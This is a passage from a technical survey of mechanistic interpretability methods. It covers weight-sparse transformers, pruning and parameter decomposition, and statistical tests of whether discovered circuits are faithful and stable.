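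The steering result is good evidence that the verb features have a causal effect in Gemma, but it doesn't establish which account of the licence is right. The researchers accept that Gemma may use a shallow lookup here. Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged a similar risk. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer transcoder hides this.

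The proposed remedies either make the shortcut cost more or make it impossible:

- Add up the lengths of a feature's output vectors layer by layer, so that writing to four layers costs 4 instead of 2.
- Let a feature write only to the next few layers. This also reduces the amount of training, but a feature can still skip steps within its range.
- Penalise large differences between layers in the number of active features. This could force the transcoder to invent features for a layer that does very little.
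- Reward features whose strengths track the activity of real neurons in the same layer.

The researchers hadn't tested these systematically. A commenter who tried the first on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. This may be partly because Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for each feature. Once a feature is strongly active, writing to more layers adds almost nothing to its penalty, however the length is measured.

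There is no reliable fix, so experimenters need to test the step in question. If the graph shows an early feature acting directly on a late layer, they can block the intermediate layer's output and check whether the behaviour persists. In the XOR network the behaviour does not persist, which shows that the graph has left out a step.

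## Training or decomposing networks so that few parameters matter

A transcoder has its own weights, so it can compute its output through different steps than the network it describes. Researchers can avoid this by applying sparsity to the weights of the network they are studying. Some train a new language model in which almost every weight is zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. Others keep an existing network and split its weights into many small parts, only a few of which matter for any one input.

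### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code with a strict limit on the number of non-zero weights. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Training enforces the limit as follows:

1. Take an ordinary training step, which updates every weight.
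2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed share of the weights, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero.
3. Start with all the weights and lower the share gradually, usually reaching the target halfway through training.

A weight set to zero can become non-zero again, but only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight in its matrix. Gao and colleagues also tried the hard concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues, which gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. Because the limit is on the number of non-zero weights, they could make a model wider without increasing that number. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

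They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. Each node is a single neuron, a single dimension of a head's query, key or value, or a single dimension of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. They train a mask over the nodes by gradient descent, with a penalty on the number kept, and replace each removed node with its average over the training text. The final circuit is the smallest with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

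Averaged over the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance. After pruning, Gao and colleagues rescaled and shifted the circuit's logits to correct its confidence, which complicates the comparison with the full model. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general.

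### A complete circuit

One task is to close a Python string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model should output `")` if the string began with `("`, and `')` if it began with `('`.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive output for both opening tokens, `("` and `('`, so it marks where the string began. Another has a positive output for `("` and a negative one for `('`, so it distinguishes the two types of quote. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening quote and copies the value to the last token. This value favours `")` if it is positive and `')` if it is negative.

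The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and the two dimensions of the attention head have 41 edges in total, so a reader who started from the weights alone would also have to consider the 32 edges outside the circuit.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a marker for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects whether the average exceeds a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer, since two open brackets are 20% of ten tokens but only 2% of a hundred. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The unpruned model failed, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a low loss on the original task, because the prediction was about new inputs and the whole model.

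### The cost of sparsity, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Widening the model improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

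They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with bridges between them, one before each attention or MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. Training rewards accurate translation, and it also rewards hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other for matching the dense model's output.

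In one test, the prompt contained a string that began with a double quote. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type to "single" and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker.

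These results show that the dense model has a direction for quote type and that changing it affects the output, but not that the dense model processes this information in the same steps as the sparse model. The hybrids used in training switch models only once, so the bridges also aren't trained directly on runs that alternate between sparse and dense layers.

### Tests of the pruned circuits

A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the main experiments in early 2026, with models trained on simple English stories. Circuits in the sparse models were smaller on two of three tasks (choosing a pronoun for a name, and a simplified version of IOI). On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits. The circuits looked interpretable, but several further tests suggested that they did not match what the full models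 do.

The researcher also tried a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model would have learned this rule from stories, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary pronoun task took about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is slightly reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but pruning still found a small circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

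In the full model, the head that matters for pronouns attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept were active almost only on names.

Some nodes played different roles in the full and pruned models. One node in an IOI circuit had positive activations on men's names in the full model, but negative activations on women's names in the pruned one. Another encoded the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but did not do so at the final token in the full model. A third separated questions from statements only after pruning.

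The IOI prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could find the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 81% of new prompts where both people had the same gender, so it can't depend only on the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender prompts.

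Normalisation layers are one reason a circuit can perform a task without reflecting how the full model does it. Removing nodes makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation layer scales up what remains, and a weak signal from a few nodes can decide the output. Fixing the scaling at its values in the full model made the circuits much larger. The change improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another, so it is not a complete solution.

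The critique applies to pruning and doesn't settle whether sparse training is useful. The replication also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which usually gives larger circuits. The replication therefore doesn't show that the quote circuit is wrong, and Gao and colleagues had checked their descriptions of that circuit's nodes by activation patching. They also acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which a removed node can take any value it has on real text instead of only its average.

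In the online discussion, a commenter who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems and suggested that, in a very large graph, a search can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter recommended removing random or deliberately harmful subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes instead of removing them all at once. Another comment rightly pointed out that finding a working circuit in a random network doesn't make circuits in trained networks meaningless, but the nonsense task still shows why pruning needs controls like Cao and colleagues' randomised networks.

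### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights without choosing a task. They ask whether a short rule can describe where in ordinary text a weight matters. They set the weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and prompt a language model to write a rule for those tokens as a small Python function.

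To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units, restoring it where the rule applies removes 9 of them, and restoring it everywhere else removes 1. The rule then recovers 90% of the effect and its opposite recovers 10%. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75%, its opposite recovers at most 25%, and it applies to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test repeats this on ten new samples of text:

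| Model | Sampled non-zero weights with a rule that passes |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

For example, one weight in the code model matters at the words "import" and "from". In the same model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, and several of the rules for these weights pick out numbers of different lengths.

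The gap between sparse and dense models persisted whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the percentages varied by up to about 30 points. Most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no rule that passed. Some of them may follow rules that the method can't express, since almost all of its rules depend on only one to three neighbouring tokens. A rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, such as at "import", and not what the weight contributes to the prediction there.

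### Pruning a trained vision model

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether sparse weights by themselves make a network's computation simpler. If they did, pruning an ordinary network after training would produce readable circuits with much less compute. Zhang used vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them like tokens, removed 70% or 90% of the weights, and retrained the network to recover accuracy. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang then trained a mask to find a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's own decisions about whether the object is present.

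The circuits contained about three times fewer weights after 70% pruning and nine times fewer after 90%. But the whole network had 3.3 and 10 times fewer weights, so the circuits had shrunk no more than the rest of it. They also included a slightly larger share of the nodes, 15.8% in both pruned networks after standard retraining compared with 15.0% in the original. Pruning did not systematically make single neurons, sparse autoencoder features or maps of the important pixels more interpretable either.

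Zhang guarded against the problems that the replication had found. Zhang trained the masks to reproduce the model's decisions instead of the correct labels, and limited the normalisation layers to stop them from amplifying the remaining nodes. Without this limit, pruned circuits could look smaller than the originals. Zhang also compared circuits only at equal faithfulness.

A separate experiment suggests that the circuits contained weights important for predicting their objects. Zhang pruned 70% of the network's weights without retraining, then restored the removed weights that lay inside each object's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the network's predictions for those objects. Restoring the same number of weights from other objects' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%.

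The result raises a question about the 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues found, because they measured circuits in edges. If ten nodes all feed another ten in a dense network, there are 100 edges between them. Setting nine in ten of those weights to zero leaves only ten edges, but the same number of nodes to understand. Counting edges can't explain the whole difference, since the replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks. Zhang suggests that a model trained with few weights may organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights after the computation is organised. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this.

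### Making attention sparse after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrain an existing model to limit the links between tokens rather than the number of weights. For each pair of tokens $i$ and $j$, an attention head samples a gate $A_{ij}$ that is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$ and 0 otherwise, where $q_i$ is the query and $k_j$ the key. The head multiplies the usual attention weight by this gate. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so without the gate every link would carry some information.

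Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i^\top k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau.$$

A multiplier on the loss rises when the loss is above its target and falls when it is below, so nobody has to set the strength of the sparsity penalty by hand. In GPT-2, 0.22% of the possible links remained, which is fewer than ten per head in a sequence of 64 tokens. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% remained. The loss targets were slightly above the original losses, at 3.50 versus 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 versus 2.25 for OLMo.

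To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked components by activation patching and kept enough to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The retrained models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, most of GPT-2's remaining heads showed the pattern of induction heads. The reported numbers are somewhat favourable because, for each model, they come from whichever of zero and mean ablation gave the smaller circuits. The method also leaves the weight matrices dense, so a head's output may be as hard to interpret as before.

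### Splitting existing weights into parts

Parameter decomposition doesn't change the network. It writes the network's weights as a sum of parts and tries to find parts that each do one thing. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) introduced the approach in 2025. It uses gradients to estimate which parts an input needs, and so shares the weaknesses of attribution patching. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from later the same year, replaces those estimates with random ablations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the shared requirements:

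- The parts add up to the original weights.
- As few parts as possible are needed on any one input.
- The needed parts are sufficient whichever of the other parts are also present.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The pentagon network from "Toy Models of Superposition", which stores five features in two dimensions, satisfies all four. Its weight matrix has one column for the direction of each feature, and it can be split into five parts that each contain one column and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 3 is active, its column maps the feature into the two dimensions and back out, and the threshold sets the readings from the other columns to zero. Shrinking or removing any of those columns moves its reading closer to zero, so its output stays zero. Four of the five parts are therefore unnecessary on this input, in any combination.

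The singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into simple parts, would give only two parts here, because the matrix has two rows. At least four of the five features would need both parts. Parameter decomposition can find the five separate mechanisms because it allows more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the earlier methods recover known mechanisms in toy models, even when the mechanisms involve superposition, span several neurons, heads or layers, or have several dimensions. Other researchers used parameter decomposition to find induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task, and applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small.

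In APD, each part is as large as the whole network, which is impractical for a large model. SPD and its successor instead divide each matrix into rank-one parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each part reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. For one of GPT-2 small's MLP matrices, with 768 by 3,072 weights, a part takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. The successor adds one more part for the remaining difference, so the parts sum exactly to the original weights. Parts that belong together can be grouped afterwards, even if they are in different layers.

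### Random and adversarial masks

To decide which parts an input needs, SPD trains a small additional network that gives each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the part by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays intact. A part with an importance of 0 takes a random strength each time. Training penalises high importance and also penalises any change in the network's output, so a part can get a low importance only if the output stays nearly the same whatever its strength.

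Removing parts at independent random strengths can expose a mistake that removing all the unneeded parts at once would miss. Suppose one part adds 4 to a logit and another subtracts 4. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look unnecessary. With independent random strengths, the two contributions rarely cancel, so the output usually changes.

Random masks are less reliable when many small effects cancel. Suppose 50 parts each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 each subtract 0.1. With random strengths, the sum typically changes by only about 0.3. Keeping all the positive parts and removing all the negative ones changes it by 5, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

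Bushnaq and colleagues therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for the masks that do the most damage and trains the parts to withstand them. The adversary needs limits, because it could otherwise exploit meaningless noise in each input. One limit, described by the commenter on the sparse-circuit replication, is to make the adversary choose a single pattern for a whole batch of inputs.

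Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They report that VPD traded off sparsity against accuracy better than transcoders did, and that its parts were about as interpretable. In the attention layers, a part typically spanned several heads. For example, one part of the query weights was active on certain forms of "to be", and combined with a part of the key weights to detect "it" followed by one of those forms. A search over heads would have had to include every head involved, along with everything else those heads do. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited some weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

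### Two sparse matrices in place of one

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also start from an existing network but accept an approximation. They replace a weight matrix $W$ with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

$$W \approx AB.$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form one unit. If the column has three non-zero entries and the row has four, the unit reads three inputs and writes four outputs. It has seven edges but contributes to 12 entries of $W$.

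The algorithm limits the number of non-zero entries and minimises the error in the matrix's output on a sample of real activations. It alternates between the two factors, improving one while holding the other fixed. Researchers can then rank the units by attribution patching and test circuits as they would with heads or neurons.

Yan and colleagues first replaced one MLP matrix at a time in models from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B. Their method used less than 1% of the data that transcoders and a version of VPD needed, and produced circuits with fewer edges at equal accuracy. They left VPD's original training objective out of the circuit comparison because it did not reach the required accuracy on a single matrix.

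They also compared the method with exact factorisations of the same GPT-2 matrix, which have dense factors. These factors needed more edges for the same performance, partly because each dense unit has 3,840 edges by construction.

When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse factorisations, the errors accumulated and the loss rose to 3.90. Retraining the non-zero values reduced it to 3.44, almost the same as the 3.45 of a model trained with sparse weights from the start. That model took 2.9 billion tokens to train, while the factorisation and retraining took 21 million. But the retraining rewarded predicting text correctly, not matching GPT-2, so the new weights may reach that loss in a different way from GPT-2's.

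Removing the sparse-trained model's selected circuit did little or no harm on IOI, which conflicts with Gao and colleagues' results on their own tasks. The conflict may arise because Yan and colleagues ranked components by attribution, which Gao and colleagues had found gave much larger circuits than learned masks did.

The factors are also not unique. Yan and colleagues say the factors can depend on the objective, the sample of activations, the starting point and the sparsity limit. At 75% sparsity, the difference between $AB$ and the original matrix was 42% of the matrix's size, or 37% when the algorithm fitted the weights directly, without activations. The method therefore does not meet the requirement that the parts add up to the original weights.

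### Which network the explanation describes

| Method | Network it explains | Relation to the original | Largest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse training | A new model | None, unless bridges connect the two | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
| Sparse attention | A retrained copy | Loss 0.02 to 0.04 above the original | OLMo-7B |
| VPD | The existing model | Parts add up exactly to its weights | A whole model with 67 million parameters |
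| Sparse weight decomposition | An approximation | Similar outputs, different weights | All attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, or one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B |

Sparse training helps researchers learn how a transformer can solve a task, because they can follow every weight in the circuit. But it can't establish how a particular dense model solves that task. The bracket experiment is the best evidence that sparse and dense models can share a mechanism, since a weakness predicted from the sparse model's circuit also appeared in dense models. Other mechanisms could produce the same weakness, though, and even if the models count brackets the same way, they may handle harder tasks differently.

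Decomposition works on an existing model, but parts that sum exactly to the model's weights aren't necessarily the right ones. Any matrix can be split into parts in infinitely many ways, so the choice of parts depends on the requirements of sparsity and simplicity. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a learned decomposition may reflect those requirements instead of the model's computation, and that interpreting the original weights of a sparse model avoids this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues call their parts strong candidates for the network's mechanisms, provided that real networks have such mechanisms. Researchers could test a decomposition method by running it on a weight-sparse model and checking whether its parts match the circuits they can already read from the weights.

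## Testing whether a selected set is faithful

A search picks the circuit that scores best on the prompts used in the search, so this score overstates how well the circuit works. Researchers need separate tests. It makes sense to run the tests that take the least computation first, because a bad circuit will often fail them, and to keep the stricter tests for circuits that pass.

### New prompts and several sizes

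A circuit should first be tested on prompts that the search did not use. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for circuit-finding methods with separate prompts for the search, tuning and final test. For indirect object identification (IOI), the final test uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data, so a circuit that works only for certain names will do badly.

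The test should also cover several circuit sizes. Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC at the number of edges ACDC had selected. In the four larger Pythia models they tested, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful, so a comparison at the larger size alone would have hidden the difference.

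Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They summarise the results partly with the circuit-model distance (CMD), the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 when faithfulness is plotted against the share of edges in the circuit. Small circuits hardly affect the CMD. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 with up to 1% of the edges and 1 from 2% upwards. Measured at the ten sizes, the CMD is about 0.014, which is nearly perfect. But 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small is 325, so every circuit small enough to read would have failed. *Slaying the Hydra* proposes measuring the area on a logarithmic scale of size instead, which gives small circuits more weight.

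### Removing the circuit

The next test ablates the circuit and leaves everything else intact. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is incomplete. *Slaying the Hydra* calls the share of performance lost the "kill" score:

$$\text{kill}(S) = \frac{f(\text{all}) - f(\text{all} \setminus S)}{f(\text{all}) - f(\emptyset)}.$$

In the four-component example, kill and faithfulness can disagree completely:

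| Circuit | Score alone | Score of the rest | Faithfulness | Kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C, D} | 10 | 6 | 100% | 40% |
| {A, B, C} | 6 | 0 | 60% | 100% |

Removing {A, B, C} destroys the behaviour because D has no effect without C. The circuit {A, B, C} still lacks D, so a high kill score doesn't show that a circuit is sufficient.

A circuit can also get a high kill score because it contains components that every task needs. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore removes the same circuit while the model does other tasks, and subtracts the average kill score on those tasks. A circuit that scores 0.9 on its own task and averages 0.7 on the others gets a net score of 0.2.

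A circuit can have a low kill score even if the network normally uses it, because backups may take over when it is ablated. To measure what a component normally contributes, *Slaying the Hydra* holds some later components at their normal values so that they can't respond to the ablation. Without this step, ablating the name mover heads in GPT-2 small had an effect of 0.14 and ablating their backups had an effect of 0.74. Averaged over many choices of which later components to hold fixed, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

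### Random sets of the same size

A faithfulness of 90% sounds impressive, but random sets may do just as well. Suppose a network has 144 heads. Any one of 20 interchangeable heads supplies 90% of the score, and one further head supplies the other 10%. A search returns 26 heads that recover 90%. The probability that a random set of 26 heads contains at least one of the 20 is

$$1 - \binom{124}{26}\Big/\binom{144}{26} \approx 0.987.$$

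Nearly 99% of random sets recover at least 90%. About 18% of them also contain the additional head and recover everything, which is better than the search did.

The same 90% would be much stronger evidence if it required three particular heads, because only 0.5% of random sets of 26 heads contain all three. The useful number is therefore the share of random sets that do at least as well as the circuit. Even a tiny share would show only that the search picked out unusual components, not what those components do.

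The choice of random sets matters too. Mueller and colleagues include a control that gives every edge a random score and has a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they had more than half of the edges would score 0.75, so this control is very easy to beat. A fairer control would build random circuits from complete paths between input and output, since most search methods also return connected circuits.

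### Formal hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used random paths of this kind in a set of statistical tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, which it rejects if the data would be unlikely under that hypothesis. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence. The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to outscore each other on a prompt. The circuit's chance of winning must be between 40% and 60%.
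- Independence. The null hypothesis is that, across prompts, the scores of the network without the circuit are statistically independent of the full network's scores.
- Minimality. The null hypothesis, for each edge, is that removing it changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, in over 90% of comparisons. To get irrelevant edges, the test adds a random path to the circuit and removes one of the new edges.

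In all three, the null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so a circuit passes if the test doesn't reject it. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits in compiled networks and four that researchers had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
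| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing the year a war ended | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing Python docstrings | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by definition, because their outputs are identical to the full network's. The IOI circuit outscored GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, and the other three discovered circuits outscored their networks on 3% to 10%. The docstring circuit is minimal according to the main results, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from irrelevant ones. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the war circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

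A pass is weak evidence if the test used few prompts, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence or independence test. The equivalence test also ignores how far the circuit's scores are from the full network's, so a circuit that scores slightly too low on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. A circuit would pass the independence test if the network without it got the same high score on every prompt, even though the behaviour had survived.

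Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit is bad, so passing is positive evidence for the circuit. The sufficiency test asks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them. The IOI and war circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90% as many edges as the whole model, and the induction and docstring circuits passed when the random circuits had 30% as many.

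A circuit passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole network. With counterfactual replacements, but not with zero ablation, removing the IOI or war circuit changed the output more than replacing every component did. Shi and colleagues conclude that removal damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

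### Networks with a known circuit

None of these tests compares a circuit with the correct one, because nobody knows the correct circuit for GPT-2 small. Researchers can, however, build networks whose correct circuit they know. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the program determines which edges matter. But its networks are unlike trained ones, and according to the paper, compiling a full language model this way will probably never be possible.

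*InterpBench* (2024) gets closer to ordinary networks by training the weights. It starts with a known circuit and trains a network while repeatedly swapping activations between two inputs. The training encourages swaps in the circuit's components to change the output as the program predicts, and swaps in any other component to leave it unchanged. The collection has 86 small transformers. ACDC found their circuits much more accurately than subnetwork probing did, but was not significantly better than EAP-IG.

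These models are very small and each performs only one task. The training also stops components outside the circuit from affecting the output, so none of them can act as backups that mislead a search. *InterpBench* argues that methods which fail on such easy cases won't work on state-of-the-art models.

Results from MIB suggest that a ranking of methods on an artificial network may not hold for a real one. Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network for IOI and measured how often a method gives a true edge a higher score than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. Exact patching scored 0.28, while the random control scored 0.44. But in GPT-2 small, exact patching had the best CMD of all the methods, at 0.02. Part of the reason may be that they ran exact patching on fewer prompts.

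### The MIB benchmark

MIB's circuit track uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions. It tests a model on a task only if the model does that task well. It reports CMD, where 0 is perfect, and the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the curve, where higher is better.

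In the original comparison, EAP-IG did best on average. Circuits found with counterfactual replacements did better than those found with average values, as expected, since the test also uses counterfactual replacements. Searches over whole components did badly, partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing edges towards the circuit's size.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition on the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The most successful entries refined existing edge scores:

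- The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run that starts from EAP-IG's scores.
- Sign filtering repeats EAP-IG on resampled prompts and discards edges whose scores change sign. It then reserves part of the budget for edges with positive scores and assembles the circuit with an integer programming solver.

| Method | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 | CMD, multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 | CPR, IOI in GPT-2 |
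|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 |
| Sign filtering | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 |

Sign filtering did very well on CMD in most cases, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Arad and colleagues say there is no clear winner. The entries cover different sets of models, and nobody compared how much computation they took.

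The ensemble's CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits recovered more than twice GPT-2's own preference for the right name, so they don't match the network's behaviour. The CMD scores for IOI are now so close to zero that they barely separate the leading methods.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to EAP-IG's on three tasks, using MIB's prompts for two of them. *Slaying the Hydra* introduces JuntaLearner, which uses gradient descent to find the sets of heads that do the most damage when patched together. It starts with large sets, to detect joint effects, and gradually shrinks them. The paper reports that one untuned run beat the published circuits of a recent competitor, MAttr, on CMD, kill and net scores. The run was scored on MIB's public test prompts, not the private test set that the shared task used.

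### How much circuits vary between samples

All of these scores come from a finite sample of prompts, and another sample might have produced a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats an edge's effect as a quantity that varies from prompt to prompt, and the search as a way to estimate its average over all possible prompts of the task.

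For GPT-2 small on IOI and the war task, an edge's exact effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean, while the standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but edges near the cut-off can still end up in the wrong order. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 1.05, both with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the weaker edge gets the higher average 36% of the time.

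Méloux and colleagues then ran whole searches with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, and repeated the search on 100 such samples. The two Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small. These are the averages over models and tasks:

| What changed | Average IoU of two circuits | Prompts where circuit and network disagree |
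|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Bootstrap samples gave less stable circuits than new datasets, which is odd because resampling is meant to imitate new data. The paraphrase row leaves out subject–verb agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

Changing the settings also changed the circuit. In the instruction-tuned Llama on the war task, the circuit from one combination of settings had an IoU of 0.09 with the most typical circuit. But many of these circuits were tiny and inaccurate. The IOI circuits had 3 to 12 edges, and their predictions differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. The search is therefore unstable at those sizes, but larger and more faithful circuits may vary less.

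Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average IoU over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. But a stable circuit can still be wrong. In the four-component example, ranking by path-averaged scores would put A and B on top in every sample, and would always pick a bad set when limited to three components.

### Stability selection

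Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, uses the variation between samples to remove false selections. The researcher draws many random halves of the data, runs the same selection method on each half, and keeps the variables that appear in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs. If there are $p$ candidates and each run selects $q$ of them on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

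$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

With 1,000 edges, 50 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 2,500/800, or about 3. A single run has no such limit, so all 50 of its edges could be false.

The bound follows from looking at both halves of each split. If an irrelevant edge has at most a $q/p$ chance of selection in one half, it has at most a $(q/p)^2$ chance of selection in both. An edge selected in a fraction $\pi$ of the halves must be selected in both halves of a fraction of at least $2\pi - 1$ of the splits. By Markov's inequality, this happens to an irrelevant edge with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$. Summing over at most $p$ irrelevant edges gives the bound.

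The proof assumes that the prompts are drawn independently, that the method does no worse than guessing, and that every irrelevant edge is equally likely to be selected. The last assumption is doubtful for circuits, because an edge from a very active head may get a high score on almost any task and would then appear in nearly every run.

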